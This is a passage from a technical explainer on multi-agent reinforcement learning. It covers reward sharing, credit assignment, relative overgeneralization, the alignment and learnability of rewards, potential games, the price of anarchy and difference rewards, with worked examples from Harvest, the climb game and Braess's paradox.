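The total later recovered and slightly exceeded its earlier level as the agents learned to remove rivals with the beam, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. This supports the explanation in *Gossip Agents* (2026), which attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

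The recovered group still harvested less than it could have. Late in training, the researchers compared groups with different numbers of agents that used the beam. An agent always earned more by using it, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

Perolat and colleagues concluded that individual rewards were not enough to judge how the group was doing. They also tracked the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the episode the agents collected it and how often they removed one another. The agents could keep becoming more competent without increasing their rewards, and their competence could even reduce those rewards.

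### Later tests of the same game

A falling total shows that learning hurt the group, but not that each agent benefited from its own changes. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents benefited in this way, using a seven-agent version of Harvest. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts behaviour along an estimated gradient of reward, so it is closer than DQN to the gradient steps above.

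They then mixed two kinds of trained agents in every proportion. The greedy agents were trained only on their own rewards and typically took the last apple in a patch. The restrained agents received part of one another's rewards during training. Over 225 episodes for each mixture, an agent always earned more on average by being greedy, however many of the others were restrained. But the total harvest rose with each additional restrained agent. The prisoner's dilemma has the same two properties, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured the payoffs in a two-agent version of Harvest and found that they formed a prisoner's dilemma.

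The number of agents also mattered. Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added others one at a time, continuing to train after each addition. All five runs kept the apples growing with two to four agents, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. At first, harvesting more greedily raised an agent's reward, but every agent was worse off once the others did the same.

Willis and colleagues explain the collapse by how the loss is shared. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that taking an extra apple later deprives the group of 4.5 apples, divided equally. With four agents, the taker's share of the loss is about 1.1 apples, which outweighs the apple gained, but with five it is only 0.9, so the taker comes out ahead. A larger group also puts more harvesters on the same six patches, so loss sharing may not be the whole explanation. Five agents is not a general threshold, because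 the strength of the dilemma depends on how many apples there are and how fast they grow back.

Two papers from 2026 also reproduced the decline. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, the total reward under two comparison methods rose steeply to a peak, then fell and settled at a significantly lower level. Hardly any apples remained by the end of an episode. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with DQN and obtained both the collapse and the recovery, although they show only a single run. With PPO, the agents consistently exhausted the apples and never recovered, even after prolonged training and with various settings.

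The collapse is therefore better supported than the recovery. It has appeared with several learning methods, while the recovery seems to depend on the method. Caftory and colleagues suggest that memory may explain the difference. PPO learns from recent experience, which contains few examples of other behavior once every agent is greedy. DQN also learns from stored experience, which may include episodes from before the collapse. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

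### Poor results without a conflict of interest

A group can also do badly when its members' interests do not conflict. Willis and colleagues found an example in Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green mushroom gives 2 points divided among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

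Although the mushroom game looks like a social dilemma, an agent would generally have earned more for itself by eating green mushrooms than red ones. More green mushrooms would then have grown, and the agent would have received a share each time another agent ate one. Agents trained with PPO from the start did not learn this because the benefit arrived many steps later. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. Sharing rewards among the agents, which restored the harvest in the apple game, slightly reduced the total here.

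*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be a similar failure among agents run by large language models. Four copies of the same model managed households that could draw electricity from a shared reserve. Each was told to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could reduce what the group could draw later. Together, the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. Like the apples, the reserve refilled at a rate that depended on how much was left, and it refilled fastest when half full.

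The researchers ran 24 rounds with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, ten times for each setting. When the reserve could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round, all three models kept it near or above half full. When it could replace at most 9.17, they drew it down to an average of 39% to 58% below the half-full level, depending on the model. The households then had to buy more electricity from outside, and heavy use also reduced how much the reserve could hold.

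This experiment resembles Harvest, but the models did not learn between rounds, so it cannot show a reward rising during training. It also differs because agents that planned far enough ahead could have protected the reserve without caring about one another. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households would have preserved the reserve, even under the worst shortage, if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would have depleted it about as badly as the language models did, so the models behaved like impatient agents. Service ten rounds ahead counts for 60% of its full value at the 95% rate, but only 35% at the 90% rate.

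## Why is it not enough to give every learner the team's reward?

If every agent receives the shared reward, r_i = G for all of them, and the conflicts of interest at the narrow bridge and in the orchard disappear. Each agent then steps in the direction that raises G fastest, so the gradient formula for the team becomes

G(z′) − G(z) ≈ ε Σ_i |∇_i G|²,

which is never negative. Teams with a shared reward still fail, because real learners work from noisy estimates and often take large steps. They can also come to rest wherever no agent can raise G alone, even if a much better joint action exists.

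### One agent's effect on the team's total

Suppose the team reward G is the sum of N independent contributions, each with variance σ² across trials. An agent has two actions, and the better one raises its average contribution by δ. To find out which is better, the agent tries each action n times and compares the average team rewards.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so each team reward has variance Nσ², and the difference between the two averages has variance 2Nσ²/n. For δ to be k times the standard deviation of that difference, the agent needs

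n = 2k²Nσ²/δ²

trials of each action. This number grows in proportion to N, so an agent in a team of 100 needs 50 times as many trials as an agent in a team of two. With σ = 1, δ = 0.5 and k = 2, it needs 3,200 trials of each action instead of 64. With a local reward equal to its own contribution, it would need 32, however large the team.

Giving each agent the team's average reward instead of the total does not help, because averaging shrinks the agent's effect and the noise by the same factor. All the agents can experiment at the same time, but over thousands of trials an agent's teammates also learn, so its early results reflect how they used to behave. Learnability is the technical term for how strongly a reward responds to an agent's own actions compared with everyone else's.

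A local reward avoids most of this noise, but it may leave out something the team needs. The omission hardly mattered in one of Tucker Balch's experimental tasks, but it decided the result in another. In his *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, teams of up to eight simulated robots used Q-learning to learn to collect red and blue objects and deliver them to the bin of the matching colour. The local reward went only to the robot that made a delivery, while the shared reward went to every robot after any delivery. Teams with the shared reward performed worst, and teams with the local reward did as well as the best team Balch had programmed by hand. The local reward left out little because each delivery counted directly towards G and the robots had built-in routines for avoiding one another.

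The result was the opposite in soccer. Balch (1997), in *Learning Roles*, trained teams of four robots against a fixed, hand-programmed team. Each robot chose between moving to the ball, getting behind it and moving to the back of the field. With the shared reward, every robot received +1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponents did. With the local reward, only the robot closest to the ball received these amounts. Over ten series of 100 games, teams with the shared reward won 6 points to 4 on average, while teams with the local reward lost 4 to 6.

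The local reward gave a robot little reason to defend, since a defender is often closest to the ball when the opponents score and rarely when its own team does. All four robots learned the same behaviour with the local reward, whereas they tended to learn different roles with the shared reward. But policies took longer to settle with the shared reward, even in the task where it produced better results. After 100 games, robots with the shared reward still changed their policies 0.25 times per game on average, compared with 0.05 for robots with the local reward.

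The shared reward also produced the most varied teams in foraging, where Balch found that more varied teams performed worse. Variety may not have caused the worse performance. The robots started with different random policies, so some of the remaining variety may only mean that they had learned less. Kaminka and Douchan, who also studied foraging, argue that swarms can perform better when their robots adapt to different roles.

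### Lazy agents and larger teams

A shared reward can also train an agent to do nothing. Suppose robot A delivers 10 rock samples per trial while robot B, which is untrained, stands still. If B tries to help, it delivers one sample but gets in A's way, and A delivers only seven. The shared reward falls from 10 to 8, so B learns to stand still, even if the pair could deliver 16 samples after B had practised. With a local reward, B would earn 1 for trying and 0 for standing still, so it would keep practising.

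Researchers call an agent like B lazy, although it is only following its reward. Panait and Luke link laziness to the loss of gradient in one-sided contests. B's learning curve can also mislead an observer, because B's reward rose along with A's while A was learning, even though B learned nothing. The Red Queen effect can therefore occur between partners as well as rivals.

In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied how these problems depend on team size. Each member received the average of all members' individual rewards. They proved that the information an agent's behaviour carries about this average tends to zero as the team grows. They also proved that sharing rewards can help a learner, because it can reward an action whose only benefit is to make another agent's reward possible.

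The simplest experiment had four locations. Visiting one gave no reward itself, but it switched on a reward at another. The remaining two were useless. A single agent failed to learn the value of the switch and earned 25.2% of the best possible reward. With two agents, one could collect a reward while the other visited the switch, so the shared average rewarded both actions. The pair earned 66.5% of its best possible reward. In larger teams, the agents learned more similar values for all actions, and they went to the switch too often.

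In Cleanup, a game where apples grow back faster when agents clean a nearby river, the average reward was highest with two or four agents, half of them cleaning and half picking apples. With six agents, three specialised in cleaning, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch of river. Teams of two to four also did best in Neural MMO, a larger game where agents had to find both food and water.

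These declines began too early for the noise calculation alone to explain them, since going from four agents to six should raise the number of trials needed by only half. The reward was an average, so some of the decline in Cleanup may also come from dividing the apples on one map among more agents. The duplicated cleaning is better evidence than the falling reward that the agents had not learned what each could usefully contribute.

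### The climb game

Even if the agents measured every average perfectly, a shared reward might still lead them to the wrong joint action. A standard example is the climb game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | B chooses a | B chooses b | B chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
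| **A chooses b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A chooses c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), which earns 11. But at the start of learning B chooses at random, so A's average rewards are

- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 ≈ −5.7
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 ≈ 1.7

Action a looks like the worst of the three, so A learns to avoid it. B's averages for a, b and c are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so B also moves towards c. From (c, c), which earns 5, A can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b, and B can then raise it to 7 by also switching to b. The agents stay at (b, b) because it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if only one of them switches, the reward falls to 6 or less. The team's reward rises at every step but stops at 7, even though 11 is available.

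This failure is called relative overgeneralization. The agents settle on actions that are safe with many partners instead of the ones that are best with the right partner. More trials would not help, because a averages −6.3 against a random partner. If B divided its other choices equally between b and c, it would have to choose a more than 61% of the time for a to become A's best action. Panait and Luke report that Claus and Boutilier showed that agents may miss the best joint action even when they see each other's choices.

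In the same game, two changes that would each raise the reward on their own can lower it when made together. Suppose the agents are at (a, c), which earns 0. A can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b, and B can raise it to 11 by switching to a. If both switch at once, they arrive at (b, a) and earn −30.

The gradient formula adds up the agents' separate effects, here 6 + 11 = 17, but leaves out the effect of combining the two changes, here −47. That effect is negligible when the steps are small enough, but switching from one action to another is a large step. If the agents took turns, they would avoid this loss but might not reach the best result. If B moves first, the team reaches 11 and stays there, but if A moves first, B's best reply is b and the team stops at 7.

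### Balance, performance and lenience

Liviu Panait and his colleagues found a similar preference for safe combinations in cooperative coevolution, where each agent has its own population of candidate behaviours and each candidate is scored in trials with partners from the other populations. According to Panait and Luke's summary, these populations sometimes evolve towards balance instead of performance. They adapt to one another's current members, including very poor ones, when the aim should be to find the behaviour that would do best with an ideal partner.

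Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, tested a remedy on a problem where two agents each choose a number from 0 to 64. The reward peaks at 950 when both choose 16 and at 1050 when both choose 48, but the lower peak is much broader. If one agent's choice is off by 8, the team loses about 8 points at the lower peak and about 150 at the higher one.

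The remedy is to try each candidate with several partners and keep only its best result. With one partner, 250 runs ended at an average reward of 960, which suggests most finished on the lower hill. With ten partners, the average was 1042. Using ten partners for the first five rounds and two after that raised it to 1047 with the same total number of trials. This schedule also did better than nearly every fixed number of partners in three of four further tests, and the fourth showed no significant difference.

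In an approach called lenience, a learner usually ignores low rewards early on, when they often mean only that its partner was experimenting. It starts counting them once the partner has settled down, because they are then informative.

In the reinforcement learning version, each action has an estimated value and a temperature, which falls slightly every time the agent chooses that action. A reward above the estimate always raises it. A reward below the estimate lowers it only with some probability, which increases as the temperature falls. With the published settings, this probability is about 1% after 1,000 tries of the action and about 97% after 2,000. In the climb game, an agent that ignores the early penalties learns that action a can earn 11 and action b at most 7.

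Lenient learners reached (a, a) in an average of 992.4 out of 1,000 runs. A variant of the game in which (b, b) earns 14 or 0 with equal probability shows why lenience has to decrease. An agent that remembered only its best results would choose b, even though (b, b) averages 7. In this variant, lenient learners reached (a, a) in 999.0 out of 1,000 runs. When every joint action had a random reward, they reached it in 935.2 out of 1,000 runs, while an earlier method called FMQ reached it in only about 40% of runs.

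Lenience works only if the agents come across the right combination. Two agents with three actions each will find it on average once in nine random trials, but ten such agents will find it only once in 59,049. Panait and colleagues left open whether their method would work for teams of tens or hundreds. In their 2005 survey, Panait and Luke knew of only one algorithm that was guaranteed to find the best joint behaviour in cooperative games with many states, and the resources it needed grew exponentially with the number of agents.

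The best joint action is also not always the best choice for a designer. Panait and colleagues note that relative overgeneralization may favour robust behaviour, which matters more than peak performance in some problems. For example, action c would be a reasonable choice for an agent with an unreliable partner.

### When nobody stays behind

Exploration can make the best joint action hard to find in large teams. *Solving the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which N agents share a reward for crossing a bridge. If k of them cross, the reward is k/(N − 1), but if all N cross, the bridge collapses and the reward is zero, so the best plan is for exactly one agent to stay behind.

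Suppose agent i crosses with probability p_i. The expected reward is then

[ Σ p_i − N Π p_i ] / (N − 1),

where Π p_i is the probability that everyone crosses. Crossing more often lowers the expected reward only if the probability that all the other agents cross is greater than 1/N. If the others all cross with the same probability p, this requires

p > N^(−1/(N−1)),

which is 0.58 for three agents, 0.82 for 15 and 0.92 for 50.

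At first the agents choose at random among ten actions, so 15 agents would all cross about once in 10¹⁵ trials. They therefore have no collapses to learn from, and every agent learns to cross more often. Learning algorithms also keep some randomness in the agents' choices so that they continue to explore, and in a large team this can hold p below the threshold. Crossing more often then still raises every agent's expected reward, so none of them learns to stay behind.

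Fu and colleagues tested a multi-agent form of PPO and a tuned version of QMIX, which learns to build the team's value from a separate estimate for each agent. The best possible reward was 1.

| Number of agents | Multi-agent PPO | Tuned QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
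| 40 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

"Diffusion of responsibility" is a term from social psychology for people becoming less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders are present. Fu and colleagues argue that the agents fail because of how they explore, not because of credit assignment. Selfishness cannot explain the failure either, because the agents all receive the same reward.

The calculation supports the paper's argument about the bridge. As long as the others explore enough, crossing more often raises the team's expected reward. Even an exact measure of the agent's own contribution, such as the difference reward, would therefore encourage it to cross. Tests of two algorithms on a one-step task are not enough to support the wider claim that the same problem occurs in complex games such as StarCraft. The paper proposes Policy Resonance, a change to the exploration method that can be added to existing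 algorithms.

The bridge is another case where simultaneous changes are harmful. If five of the seven agents cross, the reward is 0.83. Either of the other two can raise it to 1 by crossing, but if both cross, it falls to zero.

### Hidden gifts

A team of two can also fail if neither agent can tell when the other has helped it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) designed a task with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn a further 1.0 when both doors are open. The reward is only partly shared, but the agents' interests do not conflict, because an agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around its position, so when it finds the key, it cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it and left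 it there. Malenfant and Richards call leaving the key for the other agent a hidden gift.

The nine algorithms tested included independent learners and several methods designed for credit assignment in teams. After training, all nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Four of them, including QMIX, entirely stopped dropping the key. Three others, all based on PPO, learned to open individual doors and earned more total reward than random agents, but won the collective reward less often.

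An agent that drops the key too early loses its own reward, and one that drops it at the right time gains only if its partner has learned to use the key. Early in training the partner usually has not learned this, so keeping the key seems just as good. The climb game is similar, because its best action also looks poor until the partner has learned its part.

Malenfant and Richards then told the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key, but this did not help. Telling the agents their own last action raised one algorithm's success rate far above that of random agents. That algorithm was a plain policy-gradient method, which follows the estimated gradient of reward without PPO's limits on each update. The other three algorithms in this test, including QMIX and a multi-agent version of PPO, still failed.

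The improvement suggests that credit assignment was part of the problem, since an agent can't connect dropping the key with a later reward unless it has some record of having dropped it. Poor exploration alone is a less likely explanation, because MAVEN, one of the nine original algorithms, was designed to explore more thoroughly and also failed. Noise from a large team cannot be the cause, as each agent had only one partner. In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards say they have not fully explained why the PPO-based methods failed.

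The successful policy-gradient agents were still erratic. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the partner's learning, which keeps changing the value of leaving the key, so they added a correction to the gradient. The most stable version uses only the agent's own policy, but the designer must be able to separate the individual and collective parts of the reward. They compared it with two forms of LOLA, a method that accounts for how the partner learns but needs access to the partner's policy. After a week of training, both forms reached a similar median success rate but fluctuated more.

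## When does a gain for one learner guarantee a gain for the team?

If an agent's reward is G itself, any change of its own that raises its reward also raises G. Many other rewards have this property. A reward r_i is aligned with G if, for any two actions z_i and z_i′ of agent i and any fixed actions z_-i of the others,

sign[ r_i(z_i′, z_-i) − r_i(z_i, z_-i) ] = sign[ G(z_i′, z_-i) − G(z_i, z_-i) ].

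Wolpert and Tumer use the term "factored" for the case where agent i's reward and the team objective always both rise, both fall or both stay the same when agent i alone changes. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on credit assignment in teams whose members act in turn, still uses the same term and definition.

A weaker condition, that G rises whenever all the rewards rise together, does not guarantee that one learner's gain helps the team. G meets this condition when it is the sum of the rewards. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) showed the problem with the bar problem in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. Every week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. In one version, only one night had any value, and k visitors on that night produced a total enjoyment of 7k·e^(−k/6), which peaks at about 15.5 when six agents come. Each agent's reward was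 an equal share of the total for its night.

Every agent gains by joining the crowd on the valuable night, because even a small share of that night is worth something and any other night is worth nothing. If all 168 agents come, the total is almost zero. In the experiment, results under equal shares were poor and got worse with time, while agents that received G itself reached the best result after about 1,250 weeks. The weaker condition fails because no agent controls whether all the rewards rise together, whereas alignment concerns only the agent's own action, which it does control.

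### The alignment theorem

Wolpert and Tumer proved that a reward is aligned exactly when it has the form

r_i(z) = f_i( G(z), z_-i ),

where f_i increases with G. The other agents' actions can enter the reward in any way, but agent i's own action can affect it only through G. (In the original version, for systems that develop over time, f_i may also depend on the past, which the agent can no longer change.)

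For the first half of the proof, suppose that r_i has this form and that only agent i changes. Then z_-i stays fixed, so r_i can change only if G does, and the two move in the same direction because f_i increases with G.

Now suppose instead that r_i is aligned, and again hold z_-i fixed. If two of the agent's actions lead to the same G, they must earn the same r_i, so r_i is a function of G and z_-i alone. If one action leads to a higher G than another, it must earn a higher r_i, so the function increases with G.

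A designer can therefore choose among many aligned rewards. Twice G is aligned, and so is G minus any quantity that depends only on the other agents, because that quantity cancels when agent i compares its own options. The difference reward has this second form, as do the rewards in *COSAC*, which subtract from the team reward a baseline that depends only on the agents that have already acted.

An aligned reward can still produce a misleading learning curve. Suppose agent A's reward is G + 5z_B, where agent B's action z_B is 0 or 1. While exploring, B switches from 0 to 1, and G falls from 10 to 8. A's reward rises from 10 to 13, although A did not change its action and the team is doing worse. Wolpert and Tumer point out that the reverse can also happen, with one agent's improvement raising G but reducing the others' rewards by any amount. Alignment guarantees only that an agent's own changes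 move its reward and G in the same direction. Unless the reward is G itself, or G on a different scale, a designer has to track G separately.

### Learnability and its conflict with alignment

Many aligned rewards are hard to learn from, and learnability puts a number on the difficulty. In the version that Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, use, the learnability of r_i between two joint actions z and z′ is

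| r_i(z) − r_i(z_i′, z_-i) | / | r_i(z) − r_i(z_i, z_-i′) |.

The top line is the signal, which is the change in reward when only agent i changes. The bottom line is the noise, which is the change in reward when only the other agents change. Averaging over many alternatives z′ gives the learnability at z.

Suppose G is the sum of N independent contributions that follow the same bell curve. For the shared reward, the average signal divided by the average noise is then 1/√(N − 1). In a team of 101, the other agents' changes therefore move the reward ten times as much, on average, as the agent's own. The number of trials an agent needs grows roughly with the square of the noise, so in the earlier calculation that number grew in proportion to team size.

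In the bar problem, when all seven nights counted equally, agents that received G took about 6,500 weeks to reach the best result. Wolpert and colleagues attribute the delay to the other agents diluting the signal. Learnability does not capture everything that affects learning. Wolpert and Tumer recommend using it to choose between rewards, not to predict how well an agent will do.

At the other extreme, a reward that depends only on the agent's own action has no noise at all. Its learnability is infinite, and Wolpert and Tumer call it perfectly learnable. In general, such a reward cannot also be aligned. Their counterexample has two agents that each choose any number, positive or negative, with

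G = z_1 × z_2.

Agent 1 raises G by choosing a higher number when agent 2 chooses 2, but a lower number when agent 2 chooses −2. A reward that depends only on z_1 ranks agent 1's options in the same order in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

A reward can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly learnable only if the correct ranking of an agent's actions never depends on what the other agents do. This condition holds when G is the sum of the agents' separate contributions, and Balch's foraging robots came close to meeting it. Soccer robots don't meet it, because a robot should defend if its teammates are attacking and attack if they are all defending. Any task that needs coordination therefore requires a compromise between alignment and learnability. Wolpert and Tumer advise giving alignment more weight as the agents approach an equilibrium, since a slightly misaligned reward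 could make them settle on the wrong one.

### The degree of alignment

Choosing a compromise requires a measure of partial alignment. Agogino and Tumer define the degree of alignment at a joint action z as the share of agent i's alternative actions for which r_i and G move in the same direction. Leaving ties aside, a reward scores 1 if it is fully aligned and 0 if every change that helps the agent hurts the team.

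The local rewards at the narrow bridge score 0, because a robot that switches from giving way to pushing on always raises its own reward and lowers G. With the longer, 30-second jam, they score one half. If the other robot gives way, pushing on still raises the robot's own reward and lowers G, but if the other robot also pushes on, the switch lowers both.

In larger problems, a designer can estimate the score by sampling. Agogino and Tumer did this for 30 simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest. G counted only the closest observation of each point, while a local reward credited each rover for all its observations. The researchers recorded the situations the rovers encountered while moving at random, then calculated the alignment and learnability of each reward in those situations.

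The local reward was perfectly learnable but poorly aligned with G, and in some kinds of situation it moved against G more often than with it. The shared reward was fully aligned but generally hard to learn from, except close to the points of interest. Agogino and Tumer report that this analysis made choosing a good reward about a hundred times faster in the harder of two tasks, where the points moved every episode, because it avoided long training runs.

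The degree of alignment counts every change equally, however large its effect. A reward could agree with G on 99 changes out of 100 and disagree on the one that does the most damage. If that change also earns the agent the most, a good learner will find it. The score also depends on which situations the designer samples. Trained agents may meet different situations than randomly moving agents do, although Agogino and Tumer found little difference in preliminary checks on the rovers.

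Both measures have since appeared in work on neural networks. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues, 2022) argues that QMIX and similar methods achieve high alignment but do not explicitly account for learnability, and that this limits them in complex games with many agents.

### Potential games

Rewards can also be aligned with a function that is not the designer's objective. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a class of games in which one function, the potential P(z), tracks every agent's gain from changing alone. In an exact potential game,

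r_i(z_i′, z_-i) − r_i(z_i, z_-i) = P(z_i′, z_-i) − P(z_i, z_-i)

for every agent i and every change that agent i could make. It follows that each reward is the potential plus a term that depends only on the other agents:

r_i(z) = P(z) + u_i(z_-i).

This has the same form as in the alignment theorem, with P in place of G. Whenever one agent improves its reward, P rises, so agents that improve one at a time never return to an earlier joint action. If the number of joint actions is finite, they must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is not a potential game, because its players can keep improving against each other in a cycle.

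The idea extends to games with many states, where z_i is agent i's policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) define a Markov potential game as one with a potential that changes by the same amount as an agent's expected long-run reward whenever only that agent changes its policy. They proved that if all agents simultaneously follow the gradients of their own long-run rewards, the group approaches a Nash equilibrium. Each agent's reward has the same gradient as the potential with respect to that agent's policy, so the separate updates together perform gradient ascent on the potential, as if one algorithm controlled all the agents. No agent needs to know the others' rewards.

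The proof also limits how long the agents take to reach a point where none could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. They need at most on the order of 1/ε² steps with exact gradients, or 1/ε⁶ if they estimate the gradients from experience. Halving ε multiplies these limits by 4 and 64, respectively. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) reduced the experience needed to the order of 1/ε⁵, even with a potentially infinite number of states.

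Other work used the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how much it would change the agent's behaviour. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proved that agents using this method eventually reach an equilibrium if their steps are small enough. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then showed that, if each policy is evaluated exactly and some mild technical assumptions hold, on the order of 1/ε steps are enough, which is the same order as the bound for a single learner.

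A designer cannot establish that a game has a potential by checking each state separately. Leonardos and colleagues constructed games in which every state is a potential game by itself but the whole is not a Markov potential game, because actions also affect which states come next. They also found Markov potential games that contain zero-sum states. Alignment with G cannot be checked one step at a time either. In Harvest, taking an apple raises the group's total for that step but can lower it for the episode, so a reward aligned with each step's harvest can still lead agents to empty the orchard.

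### When the potential is not the team objective

The convergence results guarantee that the agents approach an equilibrium, but they include no guarantee about G. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier is an exact potential game. If A defects with probability p and B with probability q, each agent's reward rises by 1 for each unit of its own probability, so the potential is

P = p + q.

The team objective was G = 6 − 2p − 2q, which equals 6 − 2P. Every gain in the potential P therefore lowers G by twice as much, and the team does worst when the potential is highest. The theorems apply fully here, and they guarantee that the agents will learn to defect.

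Braess's road network also has a potential. Since drivers want to reduce their travel time, it is easier to work with a cost C, which is the potential with its sign reversed. If d(k) is the delay on a road when k drivers use it, and x drivers actually do, then

C = the sum over all roads of d(1) + d(2) + … + d(x).

A driver who leaves a road with x drivers removes the term d(x), which is the delay that driver had there. Joining a road adds the delay the driver will have on the new one. C therefore falls by exactly the time the driver saves. The total travel time is different:

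T = the sum over all roads of x · d(x).

Unlike C, T includes the delay that a driver causes to others. C is about half of T on the narrow roads, where delay grows with traffic, and equal to T on the wide roads, where delay is constant. When the new link opened, drivers moved from wide roads to narrow ones. C fell with every switch, from 220,020 to 160,040, while T rose from 260,000 to 320,000 driver-minutes.

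### Limits on the loss

If selfish learning leads to a poor equilibrium, we may still be able to prove a limit on how poor it can be. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In Braess's network with the shortcut open, the equilibrium takes 320,000 driver-minutes. The best arrangement puts 500 drivers on the shortcut and takes 258,750 driver-minutes, so the price of anarchy is 320,000/258,750, or about 1.24.

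Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where each road's delay is a + bx, with a and b not negative. A short version of the argument compares the equilibrium traffic x on each road with the traffic y under any other arrangement. At equilibrium every driver already has a quickest route, so at the current delays no other arrangement would take less time in total:

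Σ x · d(x) ≤ Σ y · d(x).

Because the delays are linear, y · d(x) equals y · d(y) + b · y(x − y). The product y(x − y) is at most x²/4, and b · x² is at most x · d(x). Therefore

T(x) ≤ T(y) + T(x)/4,

which means that T(x) is at most 4/3 of T(y). The old routes remain available after a new road opens, so the best possible total can't get worse. With linear delays, a new road can therefore lengthen the average journey by at most a third.

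Some networks reach the limit. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes s hours when a fraction s of the drivers use it. Everyone chooses the second road, and the average journey takes 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes.

The limit depends heavily on how delay grows with traffic. If the second road takes s¹⁰ hours, everyone still chooses it and takes 60 minutes, but the best arrangement averages about 17 minutes, a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the exponent rises. The argument also relies on each driver being a negligible part of the traffic, so the 4/3 figure does not carry over to a team of three or four agents. Even where the figure applies, it limits only the final loss, and performance can still decline during learning.

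### One change at a time

The guarantee for aligned rewards covers only a change by one agent while the others stay as they are. Wolpert and colleagues state that the definition does not concern several agents changing at once. This limit hardly matters for small steps. By the alignment theorem, the gradient of an aligned reward points the same way as the gradient of G, so ∇_i r_i = k_i ∇_i G for some positive number k_i. This only multiplies each agent's term by k_i in the earlier formula for a small simultaneous step under a shared reward, so the estimated change in G is still never negative. The guarantee does not extend to large simultaneous steps, as the climb game showed when both agents switched at once.

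Aligned rewards also don't guarantee that learning ends at the best joint action. They do make that action a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise G from there, and so none can raise its own reward. But there may be other equilibria, and the early papers differ on how good these must be. Wolpert and Tumer state that every equilibrium is a local maximum of G, meaning no nearby joint action is better. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, claim only that it is a critical point, where G is level but not necessarily at a peak.

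The example G = z_1 × z_2 shows why the weaker claim is safer. If both agents choose 0, G is 0 and neither agent can change it alone, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. But if both move to 0.1, G rises to 0.01, so the point is not a local maximum.

The same paper concludes that aligned rewards rule out the tragedy of the commons. This is true in the sense that the agents cannot settle where one of them could help the team by changing alone, but they can still settle where helping the team would require two of them to change together, as in the climb game.

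## How do counterfactual rewards isolate one learner's contribution?

The alignment theorem allows a designer to subtract from G any quantity that depends only on the other agents. The difference reward uses this freedom to remove most of what agent i did not affect:

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(c_i, z_-i).

Here c_i is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The second term is the counterfactual value of G if agent i had taken the default action and everyone else had acted as they did. Wolpert and Tumer named the original form of this reward the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what his town would have been like without him. They set the agent's action to zero, which usually means removing the agent.

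The proof of alignment is then one line, because the second term does not contain z_i:

D_i(z_i′, z_-i) − D_i(z_i, z_-i) = G(z_i′, z_-i) − G(z_i, z_-i).

The two changes are equal in size as well as sign, so difference rewards create an exact potential game whose potential is G. This was not true of the prisoner's dilemma or Braess's roads.

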